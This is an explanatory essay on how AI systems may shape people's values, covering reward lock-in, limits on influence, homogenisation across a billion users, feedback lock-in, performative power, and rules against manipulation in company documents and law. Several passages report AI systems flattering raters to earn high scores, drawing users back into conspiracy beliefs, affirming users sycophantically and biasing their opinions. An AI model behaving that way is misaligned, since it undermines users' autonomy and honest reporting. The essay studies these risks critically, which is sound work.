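Counting the final scores resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can then earn high ratings by persuading the raters that its answer was good, for example by flattering them or sounding authoritative.

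Counting the initial scores can lead the AI to stop a person's values from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts and later loses interest by chance, the AI would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and it directly limits his ability to revise his values. Asking Bob again every year might not help, since the AI could have kept him in a state where he would ask for more of the same.

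An AI that serves someone's initial preferences may also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. To serve this ambition, an AI encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

Designing a recommender to ignore the future isn't a reliable solution either. Clickbait gets an immediate click, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it. A recommender that looks further ahead might account for the trust users lose because of clickbait, but it could also influence them in slower ways.

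The last objective in the table, which requires every version of the person to do at least as well as they would without the AI, gives the most protection. It still allows influence that all the versions welcome. But ordinary Bob and the conspiracy theorist disagree so strongly that the AI can't do anything for either of them.

Carroll and colleagues then change the story but keep all the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would let it nudge Diana. But a formula that uses only the scores, and how actions change them, must treat the two cases alike.

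One could object that the model leaves out morally relevant facts, such as whether a person's beliefs are true. Conspiracy theories mostly work by giving people false beliefs, while exercise doesn't, so a model that recorded this could treat Bob and Diana differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that their models are incomplete, but doubt that anyone could include everything that matters morally. Their example shows that preferences alone can't define acceptable influence. A definition that also considers truth or method might work, but someone would still have to decide which of these facts to include.

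Another reply is that ordinary Bob's −100 must be too small if he really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. He could change it to −1,000, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores makes sense only if the two selves use the same scale, and it is unclear how anyone could check that they do.

### Limits on influence

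Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work. They think AI will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to remove it. In their model, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- It shouldn't cause lasting conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should approve of the result at the end.
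- It shouldn't change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- It shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- The less certain it is of what the person wants, the more it should protect their options and their capacity to shape their own future.

The second limit has the same problem as counting Bob's final scores, since a converted Bob would approve. The third is meant to catch such cases. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as doing very little. It then adds up the differences over time and sets a maximum B:

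Σ d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]) ≤ B

Here E is the expected value, d measures distance and θₜ is the person's preferences at time t. A separate limit applies to the difference at each step.

Suppose we could score how much Tonya cares about family from 0 to 1, and an AI raises the score by 0.1. If the change lasts ten weeks, it adds 1 to the total that the rule limits. If the change is permanent, it adds 0.1 every week, and the total eventually exceeds any fixed maximum. The rule would therefore restrict a slow campaign like Irving's, but also a tutor who gave Rosa a lasting love of science. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. This allows more teaching, but also any bad influence the human tutor would have had.

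The formula can completely miss a narrowing of the person's future values. Suppose that without the AI, Tonya is equally likely to end up at 0.1 or 0.9, so her expected score is 0.5. If the AI makes sure that she ends up at 0.5, the difference is zero, although she has lost both of the outlooks she might have reached. A better measure would compare the whole spread of possible values, not just the average.

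The fifth limit comes closest to protecting the range of a person's future values. While the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should avoid reducing their flexibility in what they value and believe. *Constructive Alignment* gives no formula for this limit. The protection also weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and an AI could become more confident by making the person more predictable, as Leo was after he joined the youth group.

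Kanwal and Tran admit that their limits rest on moral choices. They say a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already heading towards addiction or violence, because protecting the person's agency may then require intervention. They present the framework as a starting point and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the maximums.

### Advisers that reason with the user

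Some designs leave the decision about a changed value to a conversation with the user. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers advisers that help people live by their own values instead of a fixed creed. Such an adviser would keep two models, one of the user as they are and one of the person they hope to become, and try to bring the two closer.

People change their minds about whom they want to become, which creates a difficulty Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. In one of Lang's examples, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. Suppose he told the adviser last year that he wanted to be a vegetarian, and now says he isn't so sure. Holding him to what he said may preserve a value he has outgrown, but always following his latest view may help him excuse every lapse.

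Lang's answer is "co-reasoning". The adviser points out the conflict between what the man said last year and what he wants now, and they work out together whether he is giving in to temptation or has really changed his mind. The adviser has more authority than a flatterer but doesn't decide for him. It accepts a radical change of direction only with a correspondingly strong justification, such as a transformative experience. Lang hopes that taking part in the reasoning will protect the user's values from being hijacked.

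This improves on an adviser that silently picks last year's value or today's, because the user can see the choice and argue about it. But the adviser still influences the user by choosing which conflicts to mention. Lang raises a similar point about "Socratic" AI, which would help people deliberate without promoting any values. He doubts that it could be completely open about values, since something must determine which questions it asks. The same is true of a co-reasoning adviser. Lang also says that solving the Anchoring Problem requires a robust theory of value change and reliable ways to detect when it has gone wrong, so his design doesn't entirely remove the need for a theory. And an adviser that asks for a strong justification only when a change is radical might overlook a long series of small changes, including ones it caused.

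A suggestion by Abram Demski could serve as an outside check on such an adviser. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he calls a change of opinion legitimate if the person would trust the later opinion in advance. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust what it would do to their wants. Demski proposes treating people's own slow deliberation as trustworthy and training a fast AI to predict where it would lead. If an adviser told Tonya that she would come to put family first, she could think it over for a few months without the adviser and see whether she did. She would have to avoid treating the prediction as advice, and people in general would have to keep doing some thinking without AI. Otherwise, there would be no independent deliberation for the AI to predict.

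## One AI system advising very many people

The definitions discussed so far mostly concern one AI and one person. But more than a billion people use chatbots, most of which come from a few companies, and each company largely sets one policy for how its chatbot talks to everybody.

Suppose Tonya asks a chatbot about the job abroad. Its answers are honest and patient, and slightly more sympathetic to staying than to going. Nobody would object to a friend who leaned that much. But the chatbot has a billion other users, which could matter for three reasons. The first is reach, the number of people it influences. The second is correlation, because it pushes all of them the same way, while their friends would lean in different directions. The third is feedback, because the chatbot can change how people write, and their writing can then help train the next one.

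### A small lean, many times over

If the chatbot's sympathy for staying changes one decision in 10,000, a chatbot that talks a billion people through such decisions would change 100,000 of them. A careers adviser with the same lean and a thousand clients would probably change none. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, mentions the fear of "hypersuasion", influence that people can't resist and that is also cheap to deploy at scale. Tonya could easily resist a lean this slight, so the large total effect here comes only from cheap deployment at scale. Good advice also has a larger effect when it reaches more people, so reach alone is no objection.

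Human advisers together also reach nearly everyone, but they are biased in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Imagine a million people who share a thousand advisers, with a thousand clients each. Each adviser makes clients one percentage point more likely either to stay or to go, at random, and so shifts about 10 people. Because some advisers shift people one way and some the other, the net effect is typically about 10 × √1,000, or 316 people. If one adviser with the same degree of bias serves the whole million, the net effect is 10,000 people.

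Real advisers aren't independent, because they share a culture and read the same books. If the correlation between any two advisers' leans were only 0.1, the typical net shift would rise from 316 people to about 3,200. A single adviser could reduce the typical net shift to about 10 people by tossing a coin for each client to decide which way to lean. Every client would still get a one-point push, so anyone who objects to the push itself would have just as much reason to object.

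When an AI system's combined influence on many people is objectionable, those with grounds to complain may be people outside the conversations. An election is the clearest case, because shifts too small for any individual voter to mind can together decide who governs all of them. The information scientist Mor Naaman says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania."

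In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Naaman and his colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an AI suggested ways to finish their sentences that favoured one side. Their views moved almost half a point towards the AI's on a five-point scale, even among those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce the effect. The researchers biased the AI deliberately, so the result shows how one bias could shift the views of many users, but it doesn't show that popular writing tools are biased.

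### Wider for each person, narrower for everyone

A chatbot could widen every user's range of future values and still make the population less varied. For example, a population might have four groups of equal size. People in one group have a 0.7 chance of putting family first and a 0.1 chance each of putting faith, art or science first. The other three groups favour faith, art and science respectively, just as strongly. Everyone then starts using the same chatbot, which introduces them to ways of life they had never considered but slightly favours family. Each person's chances become 0.4 for family and 0.2 for each of the others.

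Entropy measures how evenly the chances are spread. By this measure, each person's range has grown from 1.36 bits to 1.92, as Rosa's did after her outings with Tonya. But the population's entropy has fallen from 2 bits, when a quarter of its members put each value first, to 1.92, now that 40% put family first.

| | Chances for each person | Each person's entropy | Population's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
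| At the start | 0.7 for their group's favourite, 0.1 for each of the others | 1.36 | 2 |
| After a chatbot that favours family | 0.4 for family, 0.2 for each of the others | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| After a chatbot that agrees with everyone | 0.97 for their group's favourite, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.24 | 2 |

A fall from 2 bits to 1.92 is small, and many people would accept it in exchange for so much more individual freedom, but it doesn't measure the disappearance of the groups. At the start, someone who wanted to know what a life devoted to art was like could visit a community where most people lived that way. Afterwards, only a fifth of the people in any community do. People usually pick up values from others who already hold them, as Daniel did from a friend who loved jazz, so what a population loses now may later narrow the range of values its children could come to hold.

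The last row of the table shows the opposite danger. If the chatbot tells everyone they are right, the population stays just as varied, but each person becomes much less likely to change. This may be the more realistic case. The Transmitter reports a study in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did.

*The Convergence Paradox* warns against confusing the collective level with the individual one, because sameness is a property of a collection, and people in a very uniform market can still feel distinctive. Evidence that texts or opinions have become more alike therefore doesn't show that anybody's mind has narrowed.

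### Evidence of convergence

The evidence is strongest for writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several controlled studies, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which writers could use ideas from a model. Their stories were better individually but more similar to each other.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied the content of essays as well as their style. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Twenty-seven of the 55 had it write much of the essay. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher in this group than among people without a chatbot. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The other 28, who used the chatbot lightly or not at all, wrote much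 as people without one did. Since participants chose how much to rely on the chatbot, those with no firm opinion may have let it write more.

A second part of the study avoids this problem. In 2021, 86 students had written essays about self-driving cars and revised them after an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students had made small changes in many directions, while all three models made larger changes towards favouring the cars. The models often did this even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars. A model correcting the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that this was true only until the country could introduce them efficiently.

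If rival companies' models lean the same way, switching between them won't help much. But researchers disagree about how alike the models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed just two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers used a river, while the rest were spread across many other images.

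Schaeffer and colleagues argue that *Artificial Hivemind* didn't establish its conclusion, because nobody had asked people the same question. Many people would presumably say "river" too. Any answers to the same question will also be somewhat alike, though the researchers found that some similarity remained after they allowed for this. They could make the answers more varied by changing the instructions, so a developer who wanted more varied advice from its chatbot might not need to retrain it.

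The evidence on opinions is weaker. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with six models to deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue with balanced information and with each other. The polls reduced the gap between supporters of different parties. The conversations with models changed people's beliefs on many topics but had no detectable effect on that gap.

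Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that widespread use of the same models could standardise reasoning as well as language. That may be right, but people can write alike and still want different things from life. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which style became more uniform while core content stayed the same. Nobody has yet shown that chatbots are making people's values converge.

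### When the adviser learns from its users

AI-influenced writing is already part of the text that future models will learn from. According to research cited in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts showed signs of a language model's help by early 2024.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this feedback does not necessarily make everyone more alike. In the model, each author moves part of the way from their preferred style towards the chatbot's. Suppose Rosa would like 20% of her sentences to be formal, Leo would like 80%, and 90% of the chatbot's sentences are formal. If each goes halfway, Rosa ends up at 55% and Leo at 85%, which halves the gap between them from 60 points to 30.

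Now suppose that each new version of the chatbot learns from what Rosa and Leo write. The chatbot gradually moves to 50%, the average of their preferences, and they settle at 35% and 65%. Feedback has moved the shared norm away from the company's taste and towards the users', but the gap between Rosa and Leo is still 30 points.

This result depends on Rosa and Leo keeping their original preferences, but an influence on values changes preferences. If each of them came to prefer whatever style they had last used, every round would halve the remaining gap, and they would converge on the same style.

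Thejaswi and colleagues also explain how choices that suit each person can leave the group worse off. An author who adopts the common style gains clarity and fluency but loses some distinctiveness. When she decides, she doesn't count the value of her distinctiveness to other people. In their model, authors may therefore conform more than is best for the group, even though each chose sensibly and nobody manipulated anyone.

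*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback between chatbots and their users might also entrench mistakes. Suppose Tonya tells a chatbot that people who move abroad are usually lonely. The chatbot learns from her and from others who think so, and later tells her the same thing. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She becomes more confident, and the next version of the chatbot learns from that too.

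In their model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate some quantity. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. The group is certain never to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The danger of lock-in may depend less on the number of users than on how much they defer to the AI. With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for lock-in, and with a billion they could be tiny. But an AI with more users would probably give each of them less weight. If it divided a total weight of 1 equally among them, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI more than themselves, however many of them there were.

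People defer to AI systems to some extent. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. When a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. People may defer less on questions about how to live.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that only summarised their own opinions. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them agreed, usually on an opinion close to an extreme. However, one small language model played all 100 people. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) found that giving one model many personas adds little variety to a simulated population, so real people might not have converged as easily.

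Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models for a year, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version. But when they followed the heaviest users individually, they found a statistically significant fall on only two of six measures, and they aren't certain why the drops happened. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they care about. For now, lock-in is plausible, and some of the data are suggestive.

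### The power to steer a population

The chatbot's lean could be an accident, but a company may also profit from changing its users. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic prediction service. If the service predicts a jam on one road, drivers take another, so the prediction changes the traffic.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm can change people with its algorithms:

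P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is a user and f is an action the firm could take. The term z(u) is some fact about the user, z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the firm took action f, dist is the distance between the two, and E is the expected value. Suppose the most a video site could do by changing its rankings is make half its viewers watch two more hours of political videos a week, with no effect on the rest. Its performative power over political viewing would then be one hour a week.

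A firm with little performative power can at best learn what its users already like. A firm with a lot of it can also steer them towards tastes that are easier to predict or make money from. Ammann uses this idea to explain how commercial systems might change values illegitimately. The users take no active part in the change, and a firm that profits from predictable customers has a reason to simplify their values. Predictable tastes aren't always the most profitable, however, and clickbait may make people's tastes more erratic.

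Performative power measures reach and strength but not correlation, because it averages how far users move and ignores the direction. A firm that could move half its users one point left and half one point right would have the same performative power as a firm that could move everyone one point left, although only the second firm could swing an election.

In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services can have none, because users would leave a firm that demanded much of them. Competition should therefore limit what any one chatbot company can deliberately do to its users, but it does less to limit a bias that all the companies' models share.

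Personalisation could make a company's influence less uniform while increasing its influence over each user. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, giving each author a chatbot that learns from that author can preserve differences between authors. But Hardt and colleagues find that the ability to personalise increases a firm's performative power, meaning its power to change how its users behave.

### Lewis's conditioners

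C. S. Lewis feared a much greater power of this kind. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that every new power over nature gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. He imagined an age that learns to shape human nature completely. The few people who control the method, whom he called the "conditioners", would decide what everyone after them values, and therefore what later generations want to do with the machines they inherit.

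Lewis knew that parents and teachers had always tried to shape the young. He thought the conditioners would differ partly because their methods would work. They would also stand outside morality, while the old teachers had felt bound by the values they taught. He compared the old teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

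The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, because advanced AI could put some people now alive in roughly the conditioners' position. But he rejects Lewis's claim that influence on values is tyranny unless both sides answer to an objective moral law. Parents, artists, friends and religious teachers all shape what people care about, and someone who doubts that there is such a law can still tell better ways of doing this from worse ones. It matters whether people consent, understand what they are getting into and can refuse, and it also matters how they are influenced. Carlsmith is happy for someone to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

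He also denies that people are less free because somebody else chose their values. Suppose you can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and you create Bob because you want more joy in the world. Bob will choose joy, as you planned, but he chooses it as freely as anyone else does. Creating Bob is also different from breaking into the house of an Alice who already exists and altering her brain.

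This reply works best for decisions about who will exist. A chatbot that talks to children influences people who already exist, even if they are still partly clay, as Carlsmith says of young children. Bob may be free and still have almost no chance of ever caring about anything but joy, so his freedom doesn't settle whether his range is narrow.

Carlsmith's conditions are also hard to apply to the combined effect of many conversations. Tonya can consent to her own conversation, understand it and end it, but she can't consent on behalf of a billion others, and people not yet born can't consent to the mixture of values they will grow up among. Carlsmith notes that if everyone alive made a democratic decision that fixed the values of a long future, it would still include only a tiny share of the people it affected. He concludes that nobody should make irrevocable choices of this kind until humanity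 is much wiser.

Most of the measured changes in opinion faded quickly, which suggests that today's developers are nowhere near having the conditioners' power. The effect on someone who has had the same AI adviser since the age of five is less clear.

### Schools, churches and broadcasters

A sceptic can reply that societies have lived with mass influence for centuries. Churches taught the same catechism to whole countries. Governments wrote one curriculum for every school, and few people call that tyranny. For decades, most Americans who watched television news watched one of three networks.

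These examples are less reassuring than they look. National schooling made people more alike, and some regional languages never recovered from it. People fought over who should control schools and churches because they thought these institutions had real influence.

Unlike a chatbot, a curriculum reaches children through many thousands of teachers with different enthusiasms, so some of their leanings cancel out. A sermon or a news bulletin is the same for everyone who hears it, and the audience can argue about it afterwards. A chatbot's answers are private and vary from user to user, so a slight leaning across a billion conversations may be visible only to the company that runs it. Schools had feedback too, since some pupils became teachers, but it took a generation, whereas a new model can come out within months.

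Other differences favour the chatbot. A viewer in 1965 couldn't stop the newsreader and ask for the best case against what he had just said, whereas Tonya can ask a chatbot for the case for going abroad whenever she likes, and put the same question to a rival chatbot. This matters only if people do it often enough, and a developer can encourage or discourage the habit.

### One policy for everyone

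A developer that wants to avoid steering the population could tell its chatbot to be balanced. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tested this instruction in a simulation of group discussions. The model had an especially large effect on like-minded groups, pulling their opinions from the extremes towards the middle. This might be welcome in a group whose discussions have led it to a foolish view, but the middle is also a position, and where it lies depends on what people currently think.

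The developer could have the chatbot help each user live by the values they already have. That sounds more respectful, but taken too far it leaves everyone where they started, as in the last row of the table. The chatbot could instead present each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it, which would give popular values a permanent advantage.

A chatbot could instead refuse to discuss values. Carlsmith argues that this isn't neutral either, because it leaves the outcome to chance and to whoever is still trying to influence it. A chatbot also can't avoid values entirely, since even one that never mentions ethics has to treat some requests as reasonable and others as rude or dangerous. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that training on people's ratings favours the values and manners of the social groups that design such systems.

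So every policy makes users more or less likely to come to hold some values than they would have been without the chatbot. The state that wanted to be neutral about Amish schooling had the same problem. But a developer can choose how strongly its chatbot leans toward some values and whether the effects add up across users. When Tonya asks about the job, the chatbot could find out what she wants from life before it offers a view, and then give her the best case for going and the best case for staying. If it chose the order at random for each user, the order might still affect her, but the effects on different users would mostly cancel out, as they did for the adviser who tossed a coin.

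On some questions they shouldn't cancel out. A chatbot that tossed a coin to decide whether to advise parents to beat their children would be much worse than one that always advised against it. The company that trains a chatbot with a billion users is the first that has to decide which questions are like this one and which are like the job abroad.

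## Rules against manipulation in AI companies' documents and in law

Three companies that train popular chatbots, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), have each published a document that deals with manipulation. Legislators and courts have also made rules against manipulation, some of them much older than computers.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the current constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This sounds like Lawrence Stern's account, on which manipulators subvert or bypass reason. But the definition depends heavily on the word "illegitimate", which needs explaining.

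The constitution explains its rule against manipulation mostly by listing permitted means. Claude may offer evidence, demonstrations and good arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The condition on emotional appeals resembles Noggle's view that manipulators try to produce feelings that don't fit the situation. Claude may therefore describe lung disease vividly to a smoker, but it may not make Tonya feel far guiltier about moving abroad than the facts warrant.

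The constitution also gives a rule of thumb for doubtful cases. If Claude wouldn't feel comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out, that is a "red flag for manipulation". The first condition follows the hidden-influence view, and the second is close to Christman's test of whether people would disown a value after learning how they got it. The rule would flag James's conduct, since he would hardly have told Jacques that he was arguing for atheism to inherit Jacques's money. It is less useful against open pressure, because someone whose chatbot nags them already knows about it. It also depends on what the model is comfortable disclosing, so it would give little protection if training had left the model with bad values.

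As with the surgeon's choice of percentages, Claude may choose what to emphasize as long as it doesn't leave a false impression. Suppose a pet has died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier, and its owner asks Claude whether they could have done something. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to reply that nothing could have been done, but it may stress that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared.

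To protect users' independence, Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a slight push could lead to "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may have no wish to learn programming. People also rightly rely on encyclopedias they can't check, but under the constitution, their trust should depend on how reliable the source is. This second condition is more useful than the first, because a chatbot can influence what its users endorse, but outsiders can check how often it is right.

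Neither principle is on the constitution's short list of things Claude must never do, though Askell and Carlsmith want honesty to work almost as strictly. Both principles cover only what Claude itself says to people. If a customer wants help manipulating somebody else, the constitution's rules on avoiding harm and a separate usage policy apply. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered the company's scattered rules on deceptive campaigns into one section, after state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The section covers both political and commercial campaigns and forbids hiding who is behind a message, so a campaign could break the rule even if every sentence in it were true.

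### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

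OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also contains red lines, which are the company's commitments about how it will let anyone use its models. They rule out using the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these red lines are the same in the new version. They cover the scale of manipulation more than its definition.

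The new version is more specific about what a model should do when someone's immediate wish conflicts with what they may want later. In its example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it and help them think, but it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. Under this rule, an AI may not push people towards whatever it expects them to conclude after ideal reflection. Its role is closer to that of Lang's co-reasoning adviser. The rule rests on the philosophical account based on autonomy, since the objection is to deciding for someone, even correctly.

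Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. With the email, for instance, nearly everyone agrees that a model may ask "Are you sure?" once, but it is harder to say whether it may ask three times or mention the user's mother.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which is a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. A model reaches this level if somebody could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. The company then reviews whether its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model.

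This test is closest to performative power, which measures how far a firm could change people by any method, and it doesn't resemble any of the definitions of manipulation. It is easier to apply than those definitions because researchers can measure a change in belief without deciding whether it was manipulative. But the threshold doesn't cover how a weaker model should treat a single user, and a company can stay below it while its chatbot flatters everybody.

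### From a document to a model's behaviour

Developers have to build these documents into a chatbot's training, because the chatbot doesn't look them up. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, by predicting vast amounts of text. Developers then train them to answer as an assistant. They may use supervised learning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns high scores. Anthropic uses its constitution in both (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026, in *Scaling Laws*).

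The wording of a rule therefore matters only if it affects the sample answers or the scores. If a grader rewards an answer that feels supportive, the model may learn to flatter even though the document forbids it. Askell and Carlsmith admit that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether a written constitution has more effect if it enters training earlier. They used a classifier to score about 500 million documents for safety, then selected all the harmful ones and an equal amount of harmless text, together about a tenth of the collection. Another model read the constitution and part of each selected document, then wrote a first-person comment averaging 53 tokens (words or parts of words), which could cite relevant articles of the constitution. For a manual on pressuring elderly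 customers, for example, the comment might say that its writer would not exploit someone's fear, and cite an article on manipulation.

The researchers inserted the comments into the documents, after a marker showing that the assistant is speaking, and trained new models on the result. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others, and never for the rest. The researchers then trained all the models on 300,000 conversations meant to link the character in the comments to the assistant that talks to users.

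Models trained on the comments from the start did best on questions with four possible answers, only one of which complied with the constitution. In moral dilemmas they gave most weight to truthfulness and justice, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. They also made fewer risky choices in dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Their advantage over models trained on the comments late was about 4 percentage points for small models and 19 for larger ones. However, adding the comments near the end of pretraining worked at least as well for resisting users who try to trick a model into harmful answers.

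So the timing of training can affect how well a model follows written principles. But even the larger models were tiny by commercial standards, and picking the right answer from a list is much easier than treating a lonely user well for a year. The method also leaves another model to define "manipulation", since the term's meaning in training depended on which documents the commenting model applied the principle to and what it wrote about them. This is a version of the proposal that an AI should learn the concept from many examples, except that another AI supplied most of them.

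### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and has applied since February 2025. One of its bans covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, several other things must also be true:

- The system's objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
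- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban combines several accounts of manipulation, including bypassing reason (subliminal techniques) and trickery (deceptive ones). A technique doesn't have to be hidden, because the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The ban also doesn't require an intention to cause harm. The phrase "objective or effect" could cover an algorithm that learned by trial and error to make people feel guilty, although the word "purposefully" makes this debatable.

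A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits the vulnerability, materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not require the system to have used a deceptive or subliminal technique.

The Act differs most from the philosophers in its harm threshold. Most of them count well-meant manipulation as manipulation, but the Act doesn't ban it. In guidelines from February 2025, which aren't binding on courts, the European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant for a while, but the Commission doesn't consider that a significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply. This is a sensible limit for a law with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of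 a company's worldwide turnover. It also means a company can comply with Article 5 and still manipulate its users in many small ways.

Enforcement started slowly. The fines took effect in August 2025, when many member states still hadn't named the authorities that would impose them. That year, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the AI companion app Replika €5 million under a different law, for breaching privacy rules. Privacy law is easier to apply because a regulator can check whether a company had a legal basis for using someone's data without deciding how the app affected their mind.

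### Sunstein's right and undue influence

Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation, but he doesn't want it to cover all manipulation. One of his examples is a father who presses his adult child to visit, saying that he raised them for years and may not live much longer. This may well be manipulative, but few people want a court to hear the case. Another example is a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night!" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees.

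The hotel is the kind of case Sunstein wants the law to deal with first. He thinks a general ban would be too vague and too broad, so he would begin with particular practices. He compares the worst of them to theft, saying that liars and deceivers are often thieves who try to take people's money, time, votes or sympathy without their consent. Extending this to manipulation gives lawmakers something definite to look for. It also leaves out influence that takes nothing from its target, such as Irving's effort to keep Tonya from going back to an abusive partner.

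The English doctrine of undue influence is an older part of the law and is mainly about the relationship between the people involved. A court can cancel a gift or contract if one person trusted another who had too much influence over the decision. If someone in a relationship of trust makes a transaction that calls for an explanation, the court presumes undue influence. The stronger party then has to show that the weaker one decided freely, often with evidence that the weaker one had independent advice.

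The leading case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), concerned a closed religious community much like the one in Tonya's story. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and gave most of her property to its superior, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rules forbade members to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Miss Allcard left after several years and sued six years later to recover what remained of her money.

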